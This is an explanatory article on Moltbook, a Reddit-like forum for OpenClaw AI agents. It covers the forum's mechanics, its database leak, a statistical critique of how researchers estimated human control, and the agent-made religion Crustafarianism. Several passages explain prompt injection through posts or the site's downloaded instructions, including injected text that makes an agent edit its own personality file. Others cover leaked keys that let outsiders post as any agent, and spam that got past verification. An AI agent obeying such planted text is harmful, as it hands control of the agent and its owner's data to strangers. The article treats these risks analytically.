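# Moltbook and other social networks for AI agents

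## How Moltbook works and what became of it

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, programs in which a language model acts on its own through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with agents writing posts and commenting and voting on each other's. Humans are "welcome to observe", according to the front page. Most of the agents belong to private individuals, who set them up on their own computers, give them a personality and send them to the site.

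Within days, Moltbook carried an invented religion, manifestos against humans, promotion for crypto tokens, and posts meant to get other agents to do something. Screenshots spread around the world, and Meta bought the site six weeks after the launch. Researchers have since collected millions of its posts, because tens of thousands of separately owned agents had never shared a public space before. They disagree about how much of the material came from the agents rather than the people behind them. Much of that disagreement depends on what text an agent is given when it writes and who put it there.

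### OpenClaw

Unlike a chatbot, a personal agent can start work without being prompted, and it can send email, edit files and run programs. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free open-source software that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. He first called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after the AI company Anthropic objected to the resemblance to its Claude models, and soon renamed it OpenClaw. Moltbook is named after Moltbot.

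OpenClaw runs on the owner's own machine, where it has access to files and data, and the owner talks to it through a messaging app such as Discord or Signal. The language model is separate, and the owner can rent one from any provider or run one at home. The British software developer Simon Willison admired OpenClaw early on but was fairly nervous about it. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described an agent that bought its owner a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. He also described people who bought separate computers for their agents so that a mistake could not wreck their main one, but still connected those computers to their private email.

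OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly because of a handful of text files, which the philosopher Holly Lewis describes in a study of early Moltbook posts (Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*). SOUL.md, the personality file, holds the agent's character and interests. IDENTITY.md covers how it presents itself, and MEMORY.md is a compressed history, which the agent often compresses itself. OpenClaw loads these files each time the agent becomes active. The owner can rewrite them at any time, and so can the agent if it has permission to write to the disk.

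Owners who don't write their own SOUL.md get the default one, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Another line is about how the agent wakes up fresh each session and the files are its memory. So when an agent writes on Moltbook about waking without a past, it is at least partly elaborating on a template that came with the software.

OpenClaw adds support for new services through skills, which are bundles of plain-text instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Users trade thousands of them. Moltbook reached its first agents as a skill.

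### One agent, from sign-up to first post

An owner who already has OpenClaw running can forward the agent a one-line message from Moltbook's front page, an instruction to read the site's skill file and follow the steps in it to join. The agent then downloads the file, SKILL.md. The file's first commands, as Willison quoted them, save it and three companion files to the owner's computer. Later commands let the agent register an account, read posts, write posts and comments, and open new communities.

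The agent runs the registration command and receives an API key, a secret string that identifies the account in later requests to the site. Any person or program with the key can post as that agent. The site also issues a claim link, which the agent passes to its owner, who publishes a tweet to prove ownership. The tweet ties the account to an X profile but doesn't show who writes the posts, and at launch Moltbook had no way to check.

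Many accounts seem to have skipped the tweet. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the link to a human as optional. The site's own figures from June fit that description, with 206,839 of its 2,895,874 registered agents having a verified human.

A registered agent needs a prompt to return to Moltbook. OpenClaw provides one through its heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a list of periodic tasks. Moltbook's skill file contains an entry to add to this list. According to the entry, an agent that last visited four or more hours ago should download the current heartbeat instructions from Moltbook, follow them, and record the time.

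Sources differ on how often agents visit. Schlicht has said about every 30 minutes, while the skill file gives an interval of four hours. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 30 minutes to four hours. Both figures could be right, since the wording of the entry suggests that the agent wakes more often than it visits and that the four-hour condition delays the visit. Owners can also choose their own interval. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke their agents every 20 minutes, which came to about 400 sessions per agent in a week, and replaced the usual instructions with a seven-step routine that the agents had to complete in every session.

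When the agent wakes, OpenClaw assembles the text that the model will read. Dube and colleagues analysed the configuration of one agent, Corvus, which they treat as representative. Before any forum posts are added, the input contains about 25,300 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. OpenClaw's general instructions and the descriptions of the available tools take up the most space. The rest includes the personality and memory files and Moltbook's own directions. A post of 200 tokens makes up less than 0.8 per cent of what the model reads.

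Dube and colleagues conclude from this that the standing files largely determine what agents write. The percentage alone doesn't establish this, since a one-line question at the end of a long prompt routinely determines what a model writes about. Their better argument is that the personality file appears near the top of the prompt every time the agent wakes, while any given post from another agent appears only once.

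The agent then visits the forum. The instructions it has just downloaded rank answering replies to its own posts first, followed by upvoting, commenting, and writing a new post. They also include the advice to "upvote generously". The agent reads the feed, and the model produces a comment, a vote, a post, or nothing. The site allows one post every 30 minutes.

Outside observers cannot easily see how an agent decides to stay silent. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), six owners passed the same four questions to their agents and returned the answers unedited. One agent described the posting limit as "a maximum, not a target". Another said it would rather admit that it had nothing interesting to say than post just to be present. These answers are also text generated from the same files, so they are weak evidence of what happened on any particular visit.

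After the visit, the agent loses nearly everything it has read. OpenClaw discards the session's content except for what the agent writes to a memory file, and the next visit starts from those files. Dube and colleagues found that 94.7 per cent of the comments they collected reply directly to a post rather than to another comment. They attribute this to the memory loss, since an agent that returns hours later has lost track of the conversation it was in.

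### Submolts, karma and what to post about

Moltbook is divided into submolts, which are topic communities like Reddit's subreddits. Any agent can open one and choose its name and theme. Examples include m/todayilearned, for discoveries, and m/blesstheirhearts. There were 2,364 submolts by 30 January and more than 17,000 within three weeks. Most account for little of the traffic, and one catch-all community, "general", held two-thirds of the posts in the sample that Dube and colleagues collected. Votes count toward karma, a reputation score borrowed from Reddit.

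The skill file also suggests ideas for posts. Lewis quotes "share something you helped your human with today" and a suggestion to ask for advice on a tricky problem, along with encouragement to reward interesting content and start new submolts. Lewis first consulted the file in April, so the January wording may have differed. The file contains no specific instruction for agents to reflect on their own nature, so an agent that writes about consciousness has taken the subject from somewhere other than the file, most likely the personality file, the owner, the model's training or the other posts in the feed.

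Much of Moltbook looks like the first kind. Dube and colleagues coded 300 posts by hand and found that 103 concerned the agent's own work or tasks. One agent described on m/todayilearned how it had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone and scrolled through TikTok, and it attached a setup guide that Willison found really useful. Another had turned a family doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for the commute. About 120 of the 300 posts promoted something or were meant to build a following, and 105 discussed philosophy, psychology, governance or policy, with some posts counted in more than one category.

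The owner can override all of this. According to DW, the blogger Scott Alexander expected owners to vary widely in how they prompt their agents, with some telling the agent to post about whatever it wants and others giving it the topic. Both kinds of post look the same to forum readers because they appear under the agent's name.

Everything an agent reads on the site also exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone plants text worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating the two.

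On Moltbook, the injected text could come from any post or comment. On the day he wrote, Willison was more worried about a second route. Every agent with the standard setup regularly downloaded instructions from the site and followed them, so anyone who controlled the site or broke into it could give orders to all of them at once. The effect could also outlast the visit, because, as Lewis points out, an injected instruction can lead an agent with write access to edit its own personality file, which it then loads every time it wakes.

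### From the launch to the sale

Accounts of the launch date differ by a day. In the public dataset Lewis used, the only item from 27 January is a welcome post by Schlicht's own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, and other agents start posting on the 28th. Schlicht wrote on X that he had wanted his agent to do more than answer his email. So the two of them built a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). He also said that he had not written any of the code. He described what he wanted, and an AI assistant wrote the program.

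The front page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on 30 January, and more than 1.6 million agents by 5 February. The later figure is a poor measure of the population, because one security researcher had told his agent to register a million accounts, and the total had only about 17,000 owners. Dube and colleagues counted the agents active each day in the 100 largest submolts and found a peak of 12,029 on 31 January.

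Moltbook also went offline that day while its operators closed a security hole and reset every API key. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook database let anyone take control of any AI agent* reported that an open database allowed outsiders to post as any agent they liked. The next problem was spam. Chen and colleagues compared copies of the site's posts downloaded on 9 and 16 February and found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts in between, most of them automated messages for minting crypto tokens.

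Later in February the site introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, meant to keep humans out. Anyone submitting content has to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle, written in garbled text, within a short time limit. A language model can read the text easily, but a person typing by hand usually can't answer in time. The test doesn't stop people from running a script that passes the puzzle to a model, or from telling an agent what to post.

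Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were due to join Meta Superintelligence Labs on 16 March. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the team's approach of "connecting agents through an always-on directory". This suggests that Meta valued the directory more than anything the agents had posted. OpenAI had hired Steinberger, who created the software under Moltbook, in February, according to Fortune's *Meta acquires Moltbook social network for agents* (2026).

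New terms of use followed within days, replacing a short set of rules. Digital Today reported that they make owners fully responsible for what their agents do, deny agents any legal rights, set a minimum age of 13 and disclaim the reliability of AI-generated content. AI News' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* summarises the owners' responsibility as covering "actions or omissions", which is broader than a ban on bad posts. One user's list of the changes, posted on X, adds that Meta cancelled all existing API keys and that owners had to accept the terms and pass a human check to get a new one. If the list is accurate, every abandoned agent lost its access in March.

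### Activity after the first weeks

Moltbook was still running in late 2026. Registrations had nearly stopped long before, but posting continued. The registration counter passed 2.8 million in February and stood at about 2.9 million in June. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest dated record of posting over the longer run. In it, physicists compared Moltbook with early Reddit and collected posts up to the end of July. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives a still larger count of posts.

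| Source | Period | Posts | Comments | Active accounts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset in Lewis | 27 Jan to 8 Feb | 290,251 | 1.84 million | about 39,700 | 4,274 submolts |
| Chen and colleagues | 27 Jan to 16 Feb | 236,104 | 1.55 million | no total | posts still retrievable on 16 Feb |
| Dube and colleagues | 27 Jan to 18 Feb | 361,605 | 2.83 million | 47,379 | 100 largest submolts |
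| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 Jan to 31 July | 3,251,763 | 17.7 million | 183,565 | 7,240 submolts |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | revision of 7 Oct | over 4 million | 19 million | about 185,000 | whole platform |

These rows shouldn't be read as a trend, because the crawls differ in coverage, especially in February. Chen and colleagues could retrieve 236,104 posts when the site's own counter showed more than 1.5 million. Dube and colleagues crawled the site every six hours but covered only the largest submolts. They found the most posts on 7 February, with 44,566, while Chen and colleagues found the most on 9 February, with 57,113, of which the site deleted 89 per cent.

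The evidence that attention fell is stronger. In Chen and colleagues' data, posts made up to 6 February received an average of 31.7 comments. The average fell to 8.3 for posts from the next three days and 1.7 for posts from the week after that, more than half of which received none. Posts from the last week had less time to collect comments, which exaggerates the drop but probably doesn't come close to explaining all of it. Dube and colleagues, using a separate crawl, also found that commenting peaked early, with 814,983 comments on 5 February.

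It is less clear whether posting also fell. Chen and colleagues found that it settled at around 4,000 posts a day in mid-February. But reaching the July total from the site's own count at that time would take an average of more than 10,000 posts a day, and starting from the crawls' smaller totals would take even more. Either posting picked up again in the spring or the February crawls missed a large share of the posts.

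Only about 6 per cent of the registered accounts ever posted or commented. Of the 183,565 that did so by the end of July, 98 per cent had written at least one post, but only a quarter had written a comment. The heartbeat instructions rank commenting above posting, so this suggests that many accounts never ran the standard routine, or ran it once to post an introduction and stopped. The October count has about 750,000 more posts than the July one but only about 1,500 more accounts. If the two counts are comparable, the forum in its later months depended on agents that had joined long before.

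## The exposed database and the attempt to measure human control

In Moltbook's first days, anyone who knew where to look could read every agent's API key. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw, and 404 Media reported it on 31 January. The cloud security company Wiz found it independently and published the details in *Hacking Moltbook*.

### The open database

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. A Supabase site sends every visitor's browser a key that Supabase designs to be public. The key is harmless as long as the site's developer has also set up row-level security, a set of rules for which entries a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. Wiz's researchers found the key in the site's JavaScript within minutes and used it to retrieve the names and API keys of three agents.

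The same key gave access to about 4.75 million records. They included API keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Most of the email addresses came from a sign-up list for a planned developer product. Some of the conversations contained OpenAI keys in plain text, so the leak could also cost people money on a service unrelated to Moltbook.

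Moltbook identified agents only by their API keys. If a request included a well-known agent's key, the site published the text under that agent's name, whether a language model or a person had written it. Outsiders could also change posts in the database without any agent's key. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of a live post, and the edit still worked after Moltbook had blocked access to the most sensitive tables.

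Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last fix came at 01:00 the next morning. Nobody can be sure who wrote any particular post from before then, including the first posts about Crustafarianism and the first manifestos against humans. Wiz reported no case of anyone else using the vulnerability, so its findings show that forgery was easy but not how often it happened. At least one record that Wiz published looks odd, because it lists the agent KingMolt with 502,223 karma and 18 followers.

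### Posting without an agent

Humans could still post on Moltbook after the database was closed. In early February, the Wired journalist Reece Rogers did so by copying the commands that agents use. These are ordinary web requests, so they work equally well when a person types them.

The reverse CAPTCHA that Moltbook added later in February makes this less convenient but doesn't prevent it. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on the site, describes people who got past agent verification and ran high-volume spam campaigns.

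*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared the weeks before and after 25 February, when the skill file began to require a puzzle before a new post became visible. Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share that the site flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent. The comparison isn't clean, because Moltbook also relaxed its rules on following other agents that day and many earlier posts already carried a "verified" status. Still, these figures give little sign that the puzzle reduced spam.

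Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told Fortune (2026) that people wrote some of Moltbook's content, AI wrote some, and AI wrote some on topics that people had given it. Rogers's experiment and the open database show that people could write posts themselves. Neither helps identify an agent whose owner has told it what to write about, because that agent posts in the normal way and passes any test of whether it's an AI.

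### How many agents and how many people

Wiz's most quoted finding is that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The typical owner probably had far fewer, because Moltbook didn't limit registrations and one person with a simple script could add any number of agents. Registering also took a single request without a login, and many accounts may never have had an owner.

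Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes the registrations, but the ratio of agents to owners is weak evidence about the posts because most registered agents never wrote anything.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports a similar number of owners, based on a count of 18,651 X accounts linked to agents. Nearly a third of these accounts had no followers. Some of those probably belong to people who only read X, but anyone can create such an account in a few minutes, so a tweet from one doesn't establish much about the person behind an agent.

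Counts of agents that have posted or commented are much lower than the registration figures. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of token promotion on the site, found 175,036 such agents by the end of March, and later crawls found only slightly more.

| What the figure counts | Number | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | about 1.5 million | 31 January | Wiz |
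| Human owners | about 17,000 | 31 January | Wiz |
| X accounts of owners | 18,651 | 10 February | Li |
| Registered agents | 2,895,874 | June | Moltbook's front page |
| Agents with a verified human | 206,839 | June | Moltbook's front page |
| Agents that had posted or commented | 175,036 | 29 March | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| Agents that had posted or commented | 181,585 | 15 June | *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* |
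| Agents that had posted or commented | 183,565 | 31 July | Di Ciocco and colleagues |
| Agents that had posted or commented | 184,909 | 6 October | De Marzo, Marin and Garcia |

In June, the site listed about 25,000 more verified agents than there were agents with a post or comment in any of the crawls, so a fair number of verified agents had probably never written anything. The number of agents that wrote without a verified human is unknown, because the counts do not include how many agents were in both groups.

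The early figures are less certain. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report nearly 124,000 active agents in the busiest week. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 120,852 over the first 40 days, so their crawl must have missed many agents, unless the weekly figure is too high.

### Li's timing method

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those prompted by their owners. Li reasoned that an agent should post at fairly regular intervals if only its heartbeat wakes it, and that prompts from its owner, which can come at any moment, should make its timing irregular.

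Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, covering the fourteen days to 10 February. For every agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between consecutive posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and less regular posting gives a higher score. Comments don't count toward the score, because an agent may comment at irregular times in response to others.

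Li labelled agents with a score below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. This classed 15.3 per cent of agents as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with 29.9 per cent in between. The median score was 1.08, just above the upper cut-off.

These percentages exclude the 46,094 agents, or 82 per cent of the total, that had posted fewer than five times, which Li could not classify. Of all 55,932 agents, 2.7 per cent were classified as autonomous and 9.6 per cent as human-influenced.

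Li also looked up the first agent to mention each of six viral topics and compared how common the topics were before and after the site's outage. Li concluded that the viral stories about Moltbook were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This reading of the site has become influential, and its validity depends on whether the coefficient measures human control.

Li could not test the labels directly because there was no set of agents known to be acting alone or under instruction. In two indirect checks, an agent's timing was unrelated to whether its posts contained promotional language or phrases suggesting a completed task, and to the kind of X account its owner had. Li takes this to mean that timing captures a separate dimension of human influence, but the same result would appear if timing had nothing to do with human influence.

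### What an unprompted agent would score

The method assumes that an agent left alone posts at regular intervals. The heartbeat does wake the agent at regular intervals, but Moltbook's instructions let it decide each time whether to post.

Suppose an agent posts with probability p at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore √(1 − p), however long the interval between heartbeats is.

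An agent that posts at half its heartbeats therefore scores 0.71, and one that posts at one heartbeat in ten scores 0.95, just short of "human-influenced", although nobody has prompted it. To score below 0.5, an agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. So the agents classed as autonomous are mostly those that post nearly every time they wake, while an agent that posts selectively looks as though a person is steering it.

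The formula gives the long-run value, which never exceeds 1. But five posts have only four gaps between them, and one long gap can push the score above 1. An agent with three gaps of four hours and one of 28 hours scores 1.04. Because OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, closing a laptop for a day is enough to cause such a gap.

The recommended heartbeat interval also changed during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that it went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. This may explain some of the disagreement about how often agents visit. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every 30 minutes for another five would score 1.24, even if it never missed a heartbeat.

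The agents that Li labelled autonomous don't fit the four-hour schedule very well either. Their median rate was 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours, while an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would post six times a day. Some may have been using the new interval or one their owner had chosen. Others may have been simple scripts that posted regularly because a person had set them on a timer. Li acknowledges that an owner could make an agent look autonomous by scheduling prompts at even intervals.

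Automated accounts can also look very irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still running in early March, counting comments as well as posts. By their cut-off of 0.7, 99 of the 100 were irregular. One of these accounts performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. A script that acts in a burst and then pauses for hours gets a high score because most of its gaps are tiny and a few are very long.

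Li's data contain similar cases. In one group of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", every author was in the most irregular class and so counted as human-influenced. That is right in a sense, since somebody presumably set up the spam. But the label covers both an owner who dictates a manifesto and a script that pastes the same line repeatedly, so we can't use it to measure how often owners dictated posts.

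### The outage as a test

The indirect checks found nothing, so Li's main evidence for the method is the outage that followed the discovery of the open database. Moltbook had reset every API key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treated this as a natural experiment, an outside event that should affect prompted and unprompted agents differently.

The outage also distorts the scores it was meant to validate. Li removed only gaps under one second, so the outage itself counts as a gap between posts. For example, an agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage, has a mean gap of 5.9 hours and a standard deviation of 8.5 hours, so it scores about 1.44. Without the outage, it would have scored 0.

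An agent that posted exactly every four hours would need 77 four-hour gaps to bring its score back below 1.0, but the fourteen days minus the outage had room for only about 73. Every agent on that schedule that posted both before and after the outage would therefore count as human-influenced.

Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with a large distortion. The share of agents counted as autonomous was 47.9 per cent from 3 to 6 February, after the restart, and 39.3 per cent from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3 per cent over the full fourteen days. The outage probably isn't the only cause of the difference, because a short period also misses slower changes in an agent's habits. But a measure of how many agents are autonomous shouldn't vary by a factor of three depending on the dates chosen.

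It is also unclear when the outage began. According to Li's methods section, the site went offline at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, almost 68 hours later. The introduction gives 1 February as the start, which would make the outage about 44 hours long if the time of day is right. With a 68-hour gap, the agent in the example above would score 1.93.

Neither version fits all the evidence. In Li's own data, a group of four accounts has 101 comments dated 2 February, when the site should have been offline under either version. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Perhaps the outage was only partial, or some of the timestamps are wrong.

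Li makes two incompatible claims about which agents came back first. According to the abstract, the human-influenced agents did. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, "compared to 36.9% overall", although the overall figure elsewhere in the paper is 54.8 per cent. But Li explains the high autonomous share from 3 to 6 February by saying that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators returned. Li counts both patterns as support for the method.

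The two periods differ in length, so both percentages could be correct. The explanations can't both be correct, because only one of them requires autonomous agents to wait for their owners. That one is more plausible, since Moltbook had reset all the keys. If it is right, an early return mainly shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner was writing the posts.

The 87.7 per cent may also be partly an artefact of the outage itself. For an agent that posted before the outage and again within six hours of the restart, the outage counts as a gap between posts, which raises its score. Many agents in the overall population don't have that gap, because they joined later or had already left. So even if prompting had no effect on when agents returned, the early group would probably look more irregular than the rest.

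Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the processing and statistics, and warned that errors may remain. Some seem to remain. For example, the methods section describes a language model rating the content of all 226,938 posts, but the limitations section lists that analysis's coverage of the extended dataset as zero.

### Why topics faded after the restart

Li's other argument for human control is that the viral topics became less common after the restart. Li reasoned that a topic seeded by people should fade when they had to reconnect their agents. Li labelled a topic as probably human-seeded if its share fell by more than half or if the first agent to mention it had irregular timing. The share of posts and comments about consciousness fell from 10.2 to 4.0 per cent. The religion and the hostile posts also declined.

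But the share for the phrase "my human", which agents use for their owners, also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent. This 3.93-fold drop was steeper than those for consciousness and the religion, so by the rule about shares, the phrase would also count as human-seeded. Li exempted it because Moltbook's skill file suggests the wording, and attributed the fall to a temporary disruption of the site's suggestions.

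That exemption undermines the rule. If a phrase that agents took from a standard file can fall almost fourfold, a fall of that size doesn't show that people were behind a topic. A change in the mix of posts could cause it too. Between the days before the outage and the days just after it, promotional posts rose from 20.1 to 28.0 per cent of all posts, while casual social posts fell by 59.8 per cent. A topic's share also falls when the number of other posts grows. If 100 posts out of 1,000 are about consciousness one week and 100 out of 2,500 the next, the share drops from 10 to 4 per cent without anyone losing interest.

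The search for first mentions also has problems. Li used keywords, and those for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence". The earliest match was a post from 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it too sophisticated to come from "an untrained system" and thought it consistent with careful human composition. But the models behind these agents are trained on enormous amounts of text and write such posts easily. There is also little reason to think that later posts about consciousness came from this one.

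Li also stresses that none of the six topics started with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the agents that started them had a usable timing score. If we drew four agents at random from those Li could classify, there would be about a 51 per cent chance that none belonged to the autonomous 15.3 per cent, so this result is unsurprising.

Li also used these labels to analyze how quickly human influence fades in a conversation. Across 267 threads, the average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 16 two replies down when an irregular agent had started the thread, and from 67 to 38 when a regular agent had. Li fitted a decay curve to such figures and derived a "half-life" for each kind of thread. But replies are often shorter than the posts they answer, and word counts can't show whose ideas the replies contain.

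Li may well be right that people were behind much of what went viral, and there is better evidence for some individual cases. But the timing scores can't establish that, and 54.8 per cent shouldn't be used as an estimate of how much of Moltbook people controlled.

### Other evidence about who was writing

One argument that agents wrote much of the site is the volume of activity. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia concede that they can't fully verify the agents' autonomy, but they consider it implausible that people directed millions of individual interactions. This is a good argument against humans having typed most of the posts, but a weaker one against scripts, which can produce any volume. It also doesn't address owners who choose a topic once and let the agent continue.

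Scott Alexander ran a more direct experiment by connecting his own agent to Moltbook. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, it produced posts much like the others. Alexander also pointed out that Anthropic's Claude models, which power many of the agents, tend to drift into talk of consciousness when they talk to each other, so posts about consciousness can appear without anyone dictating them. The experiment involved only one agent, but Alexander knew what it had been told.

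Another way to measure human control is to see how posting changes when Moltbook changes its instructions to agents, since a person typing posts by hand has no reason to read them. Around 1 March, the site redesigned its heartbeat file and told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and they attribute the fall to the new wording. If they're right, a large share of the posts came from agents that were following the file. But they had only four days of data after the change, and posting had surged in late February, so part of the drop may be the end of that surge.

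An owner's choices shape even an agent that follows the site's file and receives no further prompts. *When Agents Talk* compares Moltbook agents to programmable personas, because the owner's files set their beliefs, tone and topics. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), which analysed the first twelve days of posts, notes that outside observers cannot see these instructions. The instructions and any record of what an owner told the agent to do that day are on the owner's computer, so a crawl of the public forum does not collect them.

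## Crustafarianism, the religion on Moltbook

Crustafarianism is a lobster-themed religion, mostly about computer memory, that appeared on Moltbook on 29 January 2026. Agents other than Schlicht's had been posting there for only a day. The earliest post Li found about the religion, from 20:40 UTC, announced, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Those who answered the call of "the Claw" became Crustafarians.

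The next day, an X user called rk wrote that their agent had built the religion while they slept. Forbes and the Guardian covered the story, and it became one of the best-known episodes on the site.

### The church and its texts

According to an early copy of the religion's website, the Church of Molt, from about 2 February, the founder was an agent called Memeothy, who received the first revelation in "a workspace folder", the directory where an OpenClaw agent keeps its files. The site offered the title of prophet to the first 64 agents to join. Memeothy had presumably already taken one place, which would explain the 63 in the founding post.

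Agents could install the religion by running a command from the site, and those that joined added verses to a shared scripture. The crypto news site ForkLog quoted a verse about waking up without memory, which includes the line "I am only who I have written myself to be."

A second agent, RenBot, wrote a separate text called the Book of Molt and took the title "the Shellbreaker". John Koetsier's Forbes column *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism, On An Agent-Only Social Network* describes the book as treating identity as something that sheds and re-forms over time. RenBot called Crustafarianism "a religion for agents who refuse to die by truncation". Truncation means that software cuts off part of a text that has grown too long for a model to read.

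Press accounts often merged the two. Fortune presented the five tenets and the Book of Molt as parts of one religion, and New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* named RenBot as the agent that started it. But the two texts have different tenets. The Sunday Guardian listed RenBot's five:

- Memory is sacred
- The shell is mutable
- The congregation is the cache
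- Persistence over truncation
- Learning in public

The tenets on Memeothy's site include "Serve Without Subservience", "The Heartbeat is Prayer" and "Context is Consciousness".

Nearly all of these refer to some part of how an agent works, such as its heartbeat. Context is the text the model is processing. The shell stands for the code or memory that an agent can replace. The congregation acts as a cache, a store of data kept for reuse, by remembering what a single agent would lose. RenBot's rituals include a daily "shed", a silent hour and a weekly rebuild of the agent's index, which is sensible maintenance for an agent that searches its own notes.

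### Where the ideas could have come from

Crustafarianism's lobster theme came from the OpenClaw software, which had it from its first name, Clawdbot. The names Moltbot and Moltbook both refer to lobsters shedding their shells. The religion's name also resembles Pastafarianism, the joke religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, which has been popular on internet forums for two decades. Language models were trained on a great deal of this material, along with scripture and science fiction about machines that become conscious. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander pointed out that Reddit is a major source of training data, so models should be unusually good at imitating its users.

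The interest in memory could likewise come from the line about waking up fresh in OpenClaw's default personality file. An experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests how strongly this kind of prompt affects what a model writes. The researchers asked a language model to write messages that would spread from one agent to another. When the request mentioned that the agents' memories would be wiped, 96 per cent of the messages brought up consciousness or persistence. When the researchers removed such hints, 53 per cent still did. They saw similar habits in most of the other models they tried.

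A model writing something catchy for forgetful agents is likely to produce something like the Crustafarian tenets, whether the idea of a religion came from the model or its owner. The scripture is therefore poor evidence of whose idea the religion was.

The church also gave its readers something easy to do. An agent that saw the invitation could claim one of a limited number of seats and write a verse by imitating the existing ones, which language models do very well. Moltbook's feed of top posts showed every visitor the same popular material, so dozens of agents could each have written a similar verse without discussing religion with one another.

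### Who started it

In the account ForkLog quoted, rk gave the agent access to Moltbook, and the agent then developed the faith, created the website, wrote the theology and began to preach. Alexander thought that if rk was telling the truth, the religion must be the work of an individual AI. According to Refresher, the security researcher Shaanan Cohney doubted that the bots had founded a religion on their own.

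An OpenClaw agent with enough access could do everything on rk's list. It would also have needed the domain molt.church, which costs money, so either the agent could make payments or a person bought the domain.

But rk could have told the agent to start a religion before going to bed, and the tweet would still be true. It's also unclear whether rk was asleep when the church opened at 20:40 UTC, which was afternoon in the United States, evening in western Europe and the middle of the night in India and China. Unless rk lives far to the east or goes to bed early, "while I slept" can only refer to the recruiting that followed.

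Li concluded that a person was behind the founding post, partly because its author posted at irregular times. Irregular timing is weak evidence of human control, as the previous section explained. Li also thought the absurd tone and the specific number of seats, 64, were typical of human creative writing. I don't find this convincing either, since models write mock scripture easily and often add such specific details.

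The first known post about Crustafarianism suggests that the religion did not grow out of conversations between agents. The post announced a church that already had a name, a founding story and a fixed number of seats. Other agents contributed later, but somebody had designed the basic structure before they arrived. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) instead describes religion on Moltbook as emerging organically.

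Most likely, rk's agent wrote most of the early material and rk had at least some part in it, if only by choosing the agent's personality and giving it the means to build a website. It is unknown whether rk also suggested a religion.

### Whether other agents spread it

The church's own figures suggest that a few dozen agents joined quickly. In the tweet, rk reported waking up to 43 prophets. A later post called on "the 45" to spread the word. ForkLog put the number at 64 by morning, but it may have confused the number of prophets with the number of seats. All of these figures are for accounts rather than owners.

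Zhang and colleagues found 153 posts, about 0.1 per cent of the posts in their data, and 51 subscribers in the Crustafarianism submolt over Moltbook's first nine days. They counted 19,988 mentions of religion across the site, but they used a keyword search, which can't distinguish converts from agents joking or discussing the news.

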